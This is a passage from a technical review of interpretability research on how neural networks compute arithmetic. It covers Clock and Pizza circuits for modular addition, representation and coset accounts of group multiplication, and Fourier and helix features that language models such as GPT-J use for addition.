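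A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with rectangles, as schoolbooks do for the area under a curve. Each neuron is one rectangle. Its output at its own phase sets the height, and the size of its weights sets the width. Yip and colleagues ran through all the inputs and found that the rectangles missed the exact value by 3 to 5 per cent, depending on the frequency. They also proved limits on the error from the weights alone, but these were much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent, so the integral doesn't yet account for how well the real neurons are arranged. In 100 of 151 networks with different random starts, every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. Among those 100, the approximation was within 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

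The logits of the main network were more puzzling. The Clock formula explained 98 per cent of their variation and the Pizza formula only 86 per cent, although this network's attention could not multiply. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. It adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

which is also what Zhong and colleagues' extra circles contribute. The term raises the correct answer's score when a and b are opposite and lowers it when they are close together, where the Pizza score is highest. For example, the Pizza factor ranges from 0 to 1, but subtracting 0.42 times cos w(a − b) leaves a factor between 0.42 and 0.72. The scores then depend much less on a − b, as in the Clock. A network can therefore have Clock-like logits without using attention to multiply, which makes any test based on logits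 alone unreliable. Zhong and colleagues set weight decay at 2 and Yip and colleagues at 0.01, which may be why the doubled frequencies mattered more in the later network.

### Voting among neurons

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines a simpler network that adds two numbers, a and b, mod 23. It has 512 neurons and no attention. Each neuron has one input weight for every number and adds the weights for a and b. The researchers trained the network on all 529 pairs to examine how it adds, and on three quarters of them to study grokking.

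There are only 11 frequencies mod 23, and the network used all of them. Each neuron's weights followed a wave at one frequency, with an output phase of twice the input phase. Gromov's handwritten solution had a similar rule, with an output phase equal to the sum of the phases for a and b, but here a and b share the same weights and so have the same phase. Within each frequency the phases were again spread evenly, and the waves were all about equally strong.

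To see why the even spread matters, suppose each neuron squares its input. Its contribution to the score of answer c is then proportional to

$$\cos^2\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big[\cos w(a+b-c)+2\cos(wc+2\varphi)+\cos\big(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi\big)\Big]$$

The waves in a + b − c add up across neurons and the other two cancel, as in Gromov's solution. Here this happens because the phases are evenly spread, whereas in Gromov's solution they are random. The paper describes this as a majority vote among biased neurons.

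Voting cannot remove the factor in front of the bracket, because it is the same for every neuron at a given frequency. Multiplying it out turns the remaining wave into

$$\tfrac12\cos w(a+b-c)+\tfrac14\cos w(2a-c)+\tfrac14\cos w(2b-c)$$

Summing this over all 11 frequencies gives a peak at the correct answer and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* works through 3 + 7. The correct answer, 10, scores 10.5 in relative units, the false peaks at 6 and 14 score 4.75, and the other twenty answers score −1. Training scales up all the scores, which widens the lead of 5.75 until the false answers are very unlikely.

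The network had learned with ReLU neurons, not squaring ones. To test whether the difference mattered, the researchers replaced ReLU with other functions after training, without adjusting any weights:

| Function applied by each neuron | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 0.00000001 | 100% |
| \|x\| | 0.000 | 100% |
| x² | 0.000 | 100% |
| x⁴ | 0.00003 | 100% |
| x⁸ | 0.051 | 100% |
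| log(1 + e²ˣ) | 0.0012 | 100% |
| eˣ | 0.00065 | 100% |
| x | 4.246 | 4.1% |
| x³ | 3.891 | 3.6% |

Random guessing would give 4.3 per cent accuracy. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases, so the network's answers depend on the |x|/2 term, which uses the same function as Zhong and colleagues' construction. Other activation functions work if they contain a part that gives the same output for x and −x, which x and x³ do not.

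### A remainder theorem for prime numbers

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem allows addition mod 12 to be done by adding mod 3 and mod 4 separately. For 7 + 8, the remainder mod 3 is 0, so the answer is 0, 3, 6 or 9. The remainder mod 4 is 3, so the answer is 3, 7 or 11. Only 3 is on both lists, so the answer is 3. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers with the same remainder.

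A prime such as 59 cannot be split up like this. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, runs of neighbouring numbers on the circle for a given frequency. A ReLU neuron whose input is a wave is active only where the wave is positive, so it picks out one such run. Neurons at other frequencies pick out other runs, and the correct answer is the number that gets strong support at every frequency.

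The exact theorem needs at most about log n remainders for a modulus of n. McCracken and colleagues prove a similar result for waves with randomly chosen frequencies. By their formula, four frequencies are enough for at least a 50% chance that the right answer mod 59 outscores every wrong answer by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus of one million, twelve frequencies are enough.

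McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on transformers with fixed and with ordinary attention, and on simpler networks without attention, each with up to four layers. In all of them, the input to most first-layer neurons was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency. The number of frequencies a network used grew with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. One exception was a one-layer network without learned embeddings, which used every available frequency, like the mod-23 network above. Adding either learned embeddings or another layer reduced the number to a handful, and they don't know why. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, every design favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

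The results on the number of frequencies and on modulus 66 are the most informative, because they could have come out differently. The finding that neurons respond to approximate cosets is less informative, because it follows almost automatically when a neuron's input is a wave and its output cuts off at zero. The link to the actual theorem is also loose, because the theorem needs a full set of factors, and networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that did not. McCracken and colleagues present their account as a template that different circuits can fill in, and compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting list as a queue or as a linked list.

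### At what level the algorithm is the same

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from several of the same researchers, challenges the distinction between Clock and Pizza more directly. The researchers downloaded the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published and mapped the inputs to its neurons at one frequency. The 3,481 pairs of numbers formed a filled disc, nearly identical to the disc of midpoints in the published Pizza network. They would have formed a circle if attention had already added the angles.

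Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that we should expect this if each neuron's input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. When the two waves have the same phase, the inputs form the Pizza disc. When the phases are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, on which a and b keep separate angles. Neither case can produce the Clock's circle. Across hundreds of trained networks, both attention designs mostly produced discs, and networks that received the two embeddings side by side rather than summed produced tori. The researchers conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

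That conclusion is a little too strong. They report that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention received a wave in a + b, so attention does some of the multiplying. In Nanda and colleagues' mod-113 network, attention also produced the products at two of the five frequencies, while the neurons produced the other three. The two attention designs also differ clearly on average in the gradient test, although some individual networks overlap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think the tests measure how much a neuron's phases for a and b differ, which is a matter of degree. Zhong and colleagues therefore found a real difference between the designs, but a trained network with ordinary attention is closer to a mixture than to a pure Clock.

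Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, had the same difficulty when they applied the tests to networks that had learned addition mod 31 under many different training rules. They calculated that the Clock and Pizza formulas each explain 81 per cent of the variation in logits generated by the other, so a good fit to one is no evidence against the other. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.976 in every run, which rules out Pizza but doesn't establish the Clock, because these networks received the two numbers side by side, the arrangement in which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus. For most of the training rules, the Clock formula explained only 42 to 68 per cent of the variation in the logits.

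Sager and colleagues say that their networks share an algorithm (a computation based on waves) but not a circuit (the particular neurons that carry it out). With standard training, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When the researchers gave every neuron an equally strong training signal, the computation spread to the equivalent of about 254.

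Clock, Pizza and torus networks use the same algorithm in the sense that they all represent numbers as waves at several frequencies, produce waves in a + b, and add these up so that they all peak together only at the correct answer. They differ in how they produce the waves in a + b, which depends on the network's width and on whether its design adds the embeddings, keeps them separate or lets attention multiply them. The shared description may not cover every network that learns the task, since nobody has shown that Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks fit it.

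The level matters when intervening on a network. Removing a key frequency should damage all three types. Holding the attention factors constant would remove products that a Clock network relies on, but would barely affect a Pizza network.

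## Networks trained on other groups

Addition mod p is an unusually straightforward group, because the order of the two numbers doesn't matter and every element can be treated as a rotation of a circle. Order does matter for the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, which are leaving it alone, turning it by 120 or 240 degrees, and flipping it over any of three axes. Turning and then flipping gives a different result from flipping and then turning. Adding angles gives the same result in either order, so a network can't combine these symmetries by assigning each one an angle and adding the angles, as the clock algorithm does for addition mod p.

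### Matrices in place of angles

Matrices can do it. A two-by-two matrix is a table of four numbers that moves every point of the plane to a new point. If the triangle has its centre at the origin and one corner at the top, the anticlockwise turn by 120 degrees and the flip about the vertical axis are

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad F=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

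Multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for one motion followed by the other, with the first motion written on the right:

$$FT=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad TF=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

Turning first sends the top corner to the lower right, and flipping first sends it to the lower left.

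A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that the matrices multiply as the elements combine. It is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller representations. The triangle's two-by-two matrices are irreducible because no line through the centre stays in place under all six symmetries. The group has two other irreducible representations, whose matrices are single numbers. The sign representation assigns 1 to the turns (including no turn) and −1 to the flips, and the trivial representation assigns 1 to everything. Together the three representations have 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 matrix entries, and each entry takes one value per symmetry. Any list of six values, one per symmetry, is a weighted sum of these six patterns, so they play the same role for the triangle that waves play in ordinary Fourier analysis.

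On the clock, the matrix for the number n at frequency k is a rotation:

$$\rho_k(n)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi kn}{p}&-\sin\frac{2\pi kn}{p}\\ \sin\frac{2\pi kn}{p}&\cos\frac{2\pi kn}{p}\end{pmatrix}$$

Its entries are the familiar sine and cosine waves. With complex numbers it splits once more, into the exponentials of the discrete Fourier transform.

### Combining elements by multiplying matrices

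Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm that works for any finite group. The embeddings supply the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), and the neurons multiply them to get ρ(ab). For each possible answer c, the output weights hold ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The score of c is the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of the product of all three:

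$$\mathrm{tr}\big[\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big]$$

If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity, whose matrix has the largest possible trace. With the triangle's two-by-two matrices, the trace is 2 for the right answer, −1 for the two answers that are off by a rotation, and 0 for the three that are off by a reflection. For modular addition, with rotation matrices, the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the Clock algorithm is a special case of this method. Some representations can't identify the right answer alone. The sign representation, for example, gives half of all answers the highest trace.

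To test the proposal, Chughtai and colleagues trained a network on the 120 rearrangements of five objects, the same task on which Power and colleagues had measured the grokking delay. The network had separate embeddings for the two inputs, since their order matters, and a single layer of 128 neurons. The trained network used two representations, the sign (1 for an even number of swaps, −1 for an odd number) and the "standard" representation, whose four-by-four matrices represent rearrangements of five objects just as the triangle's matrices represent rearrangements of its three corners. The embeddings contained 17 of a possible 120 independent patterns, namely the 16 entries of the standard matrices and the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 handled the standard representation, seven handled the sign and two were never active.

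The traces of these two representations explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits reduced the network's loss by 70 per cent. Removing the entries of the standard ρ(ab) from the neurons' output raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, much worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that depended on a or b alone did no harm.

The network therefore contains the product matrix and depends on it, but how it computes the product is less clear. The entries of ρ(ab) accounted for only 11 per cent of the variation in the standard neurons' output, compared with 77 per cent for the two separate inputs. Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how neurons that cut off at zero could multiply four-by-four matrices, which left room for a rival explanation.

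### The same family, different members

The universality hypothesis holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features or algorithms. Chughtai and colleagues tested it on seven groups: addition mod 113 and mod 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all rearrangements of five and of six objects, and the even rearrangements of five. They trained simple networks and transformers from four random starts for each group. In every group, a few irreducible representations accounted on average for at least 93 per cent of the embeddings and output weights.

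Networks trained from different random starts learned different representations. In 50 runs on rearrangements of five objects, the sign and standard representations were the most common. Three others appeared less often, and the largest, with six-by-six matrices, never appeared. Most runs used two representations, but some used more. Transformers used fewer than the simpler networks despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to favor representations with small matrices. The sign representation did consistently come first, but the rest did not follow in strict order of size. They concluded that universality holds in a weak form, since networks learn features from the same family, but not in a strong form, since the particular features differ between networks. More than three years later, *Math for AI safety* (2026) still describes the choice of representations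 as varying between random starts and discovered by researchers after training.

The approach also extends to some operations that do not form a group. In multiplication mod a composite number, multiplying by some elements cannot be undone. For example, multiplying by 2 mod 6 sends both 1 and 4 to 2. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on such multiplication tables divided the numbers into classes, and that Fourier waves defined within each class explained a substantial part of its embeddings and logits. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studies the task of rewriting expressions from an infinite group in a standard form.

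### The coset explanation

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments on rearrangements of five and six objects and concluded instead that the networks sort the rearrangements into cosets. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

A subgroup is a group inside a larger group, such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that leave object 1 in place. Following each of these with the same rearrangement gives a coset. If that rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5, the coset consists of all 24 rearrangements that do so. There are five cosets, one for each place object 1 can end up, and together they cover all 120 rearrangements. The sets of numbers with equal remainders in the previous section are also cosets.

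Suppose a network has to work out whether two rearrangements, one after the other, move object 1 to place 5. They do if the first moves object 1 to some place and the second moves whatever is in that place to place 5. Stander and colleagues describe a neuron that checks for this match by adding two numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if the first rearrangement moves object 1 to this place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
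| Added if the second moves the object in this place to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is zero exactly when the places match. One neuron fires when the sum is positive, and a second neuron, with all signs reversed, fires when the sum is negative. If either fires, object 1 is not in place 5, and the output weights favour the answers that put it somewhere else. Across all 25 combinations of object and place, only the right answer is never ruled out.

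Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups (156 for five objects and 1,455 for six) for the one whose cosets best accounted for the neuron's input. More than 99.2 per cent of neurons passed their test for concentrating on cosets, and for most of them the input was almost constant within each coset. Removing the neurons that failed left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

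In the five-object networks, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both had no effect, as expected if all that matters is whether the two contributions sum to zero. Replacing each neuron's cut-off at zero with the absolute value, so that it also fires for negative sums, reduced the average loss from two millionths to less than a trillionth. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

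A network that counts shared cosets and a network that multiplies matrices would produce the same scores, so the logits cannot show which account is correct. For the standard representation, the trace of a rearrangement's matrix is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The triangle's scores follow the same rule: doing nothing leaves three corners in place and scores 2, a flip leaves one and scores 0, and a turn leaves none and scores −1. The trace score of an answer c is therefore one less than the number of objects that c and the correct rearrangement send to the same place.

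### Reconciling and checking the two accounts

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The triangle's matrices shuffle its three corners, and the standard matrices for five objects likewise shuffle five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points b and b′, including pairs of a point with itself, which makes 25 for the standard representation. All of them share one direction a. For inputs x and y, the neuron's output and its weight for a possible answer z are

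$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big[b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a-a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\,b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'$$

If each point is at distance 1 from the centre, the weight is −1 when ρ(z) moves b′ to b, and 1/4 otherwise. When z is the right answer, the two terms inside the brackets cancel for every neuron with weight −1, so those neurons output zero and all the active ones raise the score. When z is a wrong answer, at least one active neuron has weight −1.

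Both earlier descriptions fit this circuit. The input term for x is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(x), as Chughtai and colleagues found. It also takes at most five values, one for each point b can move to, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that a pattern of weights has this form exactly when it has both properties. McCracken and colleagues use approximate cosets to extend the coset idea to prime moduli.

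The new account also explains why the standard representation appeared in the 50 runs much more often than another with matrices of the same size, obtained by multiplying the standard matrices by the sign. The smallest ρ-set for that second representation has ten points, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25. Across all the representations, the smaller the smallest ρ-set, the more often networks learned the representation.

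To check the account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof of how accurate a network must be. They used the account to build an idealised version of each network, so symmetric that testing it on one pair of inputs is enough. They then calculated an upper limit on how far the real network's logits could stray from the ideal ones. Wherever the ideal network's lead over every wrong answer exceeds that limit, the real network must also be right. They did this for 100 networks trained on five objects:

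| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair of inputs | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, the 55 networks without visible deviations | 91.7% | |
| Cosets alone | 0% | |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was at least 95 per cent for 45 networks and zero for about half. The researchers traced many of the failures to either a direction a that varied between neurons or pairs of points that had no neuron. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

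The zero for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks, because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves open, and Wu and colleagues accept that they may have been too pessimistic. Their other criticism is more damaging. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results pointed in the same direction, so passing these tests does little to confirm the account, even though failing them could have refuted it.

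### Which representations come first

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proved that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if the two differ). The proof covers a network with one layer of squaring neurons, trained on the group's full multiplication table and starting from small logits. In their experiments, more neurons learned representations with large matrices, although they had expected small matrices to have an advantage because they can lower the loss further. Large matrices have more entries, so they make up a larger share of the random starting weights, which gives them an initial advantage.

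Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, analyzed when a network learns each representation, and for sequences of any length k instead of pairs. In their task, every group element enters the network as the same list of numbers in a different order, and the researchers choose the list. They proved that a network with one layer of neurons, starting from weights close to zero, learns one representation at a time. The loss stays flat, drops suddenly when the network learns a representation, and then stays flat again until the next. The next one learned is whichever remaining representation has the highest value of

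$$\frac{s_\rho^{\,k+1}}{(C_\rho\,n_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}$$

Here s is the representation's strength in the input list, measured by the group's Fourier transform, and n is the size of its matrices. C is 2 for representations that need complex numbers, such as most of the clock's waves, and 1 for the rest.

Researchers can therefore set the order before training by choosing the list. If all strengths are equal, the network learns representations with smaller matrices first, and their advantage grows with the length of the sequence. For the triangle, the sign representation always scores 1, while the two-by-two matrices score 0.71 for pairs and 0.25 for sequences of five. In experiments on this group with sequences of two to five elements, the gap between learning the first representation and the second widened as the sequences got longer. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that Chughtai and colleagues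 had trouble seeing an order because they worked only with pairs, where the gap is smallest.

The formula has limits in predicting what ordinary networks learn. If every number has its own arbitrary symbol, all the frequencies tie for addition modulo a prime p greater than 2, so the choice depends on the starting weights. The standard representation also ties with its sign-multiplied version, so the formula doesn't explain why Chughtai and colleagues' networks clearly preferred the standard one, whereas Wu and colleagues' count of neurons does. The proof also assumes that neurons are polynomial and that each neuron keeps its representation once it has learned one. The second assumption held approximately in experiments.

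### Width and depth

A network with one layer of neurons pays heavily for long sequences. To combine k elements it needs products with one factor from each, but a neuron can only add its inputs and then apply a function to the sum. For two inputs, a pair of squaring neurons is enough:

$$z_1z_2=\tfrac14\big[(z_1+z_2)^2-(z_1-z_2)^2\big]$$

For k inputs, the same method uses neurons that raise their input to the power k, with one neuron for each choice of plus and minus signs, counting a choice and its exact opposite as one. That makes 2ᵏ⁻¹ neurons for every product, the minimum for neurons of this kind. By Marchetti and colleagues' construction, adding two numbers mod 21 takes 60 neurons, adding three takes 160 and adding six takes 2,240. They trained 2,205 networks of different widths on modular addition with moduli up to 22, and the width needed for near-perfect learning grew roughly as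 the formula predicts. Some narrower networks still did well with partial solutions.

Deeper networks can use fewer neurons because group operations are associative, meaning that (ab)c equals a(bc). A recurrent network can combine the first two elements, then combine the result with the third, and so on. Marchetti and colleagues constructed one that needs at most about |G|^1.5 neurons for a group of |G| elements, however long the sequence. A network with many layers can combine neighbouring pairs at the same time, reducing eight elements to four, then two, then one over three layers.

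These constructions were written by hand, and nobody has proved that training finds them. But Marchetti and colleagues trained recurrent networks on pairs of clock numbers, with each number in the pair added separately. The networks learned the representations one at a time, and the weights that carry information from one step to the next came to connect mainly neurons with the same representation, as in the construction.

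## How language models add numbers

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found, in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, that language models use waves to add numbers, even though ordinary addition doesn't wrap around and so gives a network no obvious reason to place numbers on circles. They mainly studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model already trained to predict text. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74 per cent of unseen sums right.

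Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector for every token, and a final step converts the last token's vector into logits. Zhou and colleagues applied that final step after every layer to see what the model would have answered there. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. They also converted each layer's own output into logits. For 15 + 93, one neuron layer raised the logits of all even numbers, and many other layers raised those of numbers near the correct answer, 108. The sum of the five strongest waves in the final logits peaked at 108.

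Waves with long periods carry the rough size of the answer, and waves with short periods carry remainders, such as whether the answer is even. To test this division, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the waves with periods above about 10 or the waves with shorter periods, and measured accuracy:

| Layers filtered | Long periods removed | Short periods removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 99.1% | 78.4% |
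| Neuron layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The model's errors are also consistent with neuron layers using long waves to estimate the size of the answer and attention layers using short waves to compute remainders. When long waves were removed from the neuron layers, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Removing short waves from the attention layers produced errors of less than 6. Neuron layers also help compute remainders, since removing short waves from both kinds of layer hurt performance far more than removing them from attention alone.

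The waves came from the earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, from random starting weights, it reached only 94.4 per cent, its answers were often off by one, and no short waves stood out in its embeddings or logits. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, got just 54 per cent right. With number embeddings from a text-trained model, held fixed while the other weights started at random, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs. (Why text produces waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 is the subject of the next section.)

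### The generalized helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a fuller account of the whole computation. They tested three text-trained models, with no extra training on sums, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5 per cent correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. Most of the detailed work is on GPT-J, because its neurons have the simplest design.

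A Fourier transform of GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 359 had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The peak at 2 vanished when they added the number 360, since a list with an odd number of entries has no wave of period exactly 2. The vectors also had a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lay almost in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula for the vector of a number a:

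$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top},\qquad B(a)=\Big[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\Big]$$

With one period, the numbers lie along an ordinary helix, shaped like a spring. They call the version with several periods a generalized helix, and use T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They chose 100 partly because it was strong in the spectrum and partly because people count in tens. With these four periods, B(a) has nine entries.

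The matrix C determines the direction of each entry inside the model. To find C, Kantamneni and Tegmark used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the vectors to the 100 directions in which they varied most. They then used linear regression to find the C that best reproduced the reduced vectors, and converted that C back to the original number of dimensions.

A good fit doesn't prove that the model uses the helix, but activation patching can test whether it does. The experiment replaced the model's vector for one number with the helix formula's vector for another, and measured how much the logit for the new sum rose. Averaged over 100 pairs of prompts, at the layer where the effect was largest, the logit rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's actual vector, 6.13 for the nine strongest PCA directions and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. The helix therefore keeps more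 of the information the model uses for addition than the PCA directions do, even though those nine directions capture the most variation.

Two controls make overfitting unlikely. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, and one fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still beat PCA on the rest. Erasing the helix directions from the model's vectors damaged addition about as much as erasing the vectors entirely.

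### Working through 27 + 35

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models then apply the Clock algorithm, once for each period. For 27 + 35 the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 27 | Angle of 35 | Sum | Answers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, … |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | 2, 7, 12, … |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | 2, 12, 22, … |
| 100 | 97.2° | 126° | 223.2° | 62, 162 |

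The linear part of the helix separates 62 from 162. The circle of period 100 is enough on its own to separate 62 from the other numbers below 100, but only by a tiny margin, which the other circles widen, as in the mod-113 network.

If all four waves are equally strong, 62 scores 4, while 61 and 63 score 1.12. The next-highest scores are 3.81, for 52 and 72, which differ from 62 only on the circle of period 100. GPT-J's mistakes follow this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 per cent were 10 too low and 27.9 per cent were 10 too high. Failure to carry a 1 would also make answers 10 too low, but these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore attribute the errors to the step that turns the helix into logits.

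They also tested whether a straight line would be enough. They fitted a line closely to GPT-J's number vectors (R² = 0.997) and added numbers by adding their positions along it. For answers below 100, this method was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right over 80 per cent of the time.

### Where GPT-J moves, combines and reads the helix

GPT-J has 28 attention layers and 28 neuron layers, numbered from 0 to 27. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token of the prompt. Neuron layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum. Neuron layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the logit of the answer, with some contribution from late attention heads.

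Only a few of the model's attention heads and neurons are needed for addition. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads restored 84 per cent of the effect of patching them all. Eleven of the 20 carried the separate numbers, five passed the sum to the output and four did some of both. The model still got 80 per cent of the test sums right when about 1 per cent of the neurons worked normally and the rest were fixed at their averages. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the input to each of these neurons as a sum of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, again with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75 per cent of the performance.

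This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who attributed the computation of remainders mainly to attention. The results may differ partly because the two groups measured different things. A late attention head can write into the output a wave that earlier neuron layers computed, so filtering attention would remove the wave even though attention didn't compute it. The two groups also studied different models.

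The evidence is weakest for how the models combine a and b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the angle-sum identities, but could not isolate that calculation. The helix for a + b at the last token shows that the model represents its answer in the same form as its inputs, but this would also be true if it used another method. The Pizza networks, for example, also produced waves in a + b, without multiplying coordinates in the attention layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the helix for the sum accounted for less of the effect than in the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method.

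The helix is also less complete for other tasks. The table gives the largest rise in the right answer's logit when they patched GPT-J with each version of a:

| Task | Actual vector | PCA | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

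On three of the six tasks the nine PCA directions did better, so the vectors must contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

### A collection of rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had concluded instead that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some answers. They studied mainly Llama-3-8B, but also GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, on all four basic operations. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to get the answers right.

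They plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of input numbers. One neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the logits of those results. Others responded to a particular remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal inputs. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the logit for 158. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one rule of this kind.

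Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and lowered accuracy less on other sums. Accuracy did not fall further partly because several rules apply to every sum. The rules appeared gradually in saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of an earlier method that the rules replaced.

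Much of this is compatible with the helix. A neuron that receives a wave of period 10 and is active only near the peak will respond mostly to one or two last digits, which looks like a rule about remainders. If the wave has a long period, the neuron will respond to a range of numbers, which looks like a rule about a range. Both groups may therefore have described some of the same neurons, one by their inputs and the other by their outputs.

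Researchers disagree about whether the neurons carry out a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier account a partial view, and their list of rules includes remainders on division by 3, 7 and 13, which are not periods of the helix. But they chose their categories by looking at plots, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if 60 per cent of its strongest responses matched, so a neuron whose response was an imperfect wave could qualify. The Clock account is best supported for addition in GPT-J. A looser collection of rules fits the evidence better for Llama and for the other operations.

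### Codes for separate digits

A third account, in Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), is based on the errors a model makes. When Llama-3-8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. For example, if the correct answer is 833, the model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. If it stored only a slightly noisy total, the nearest numbers should be the most common errors.

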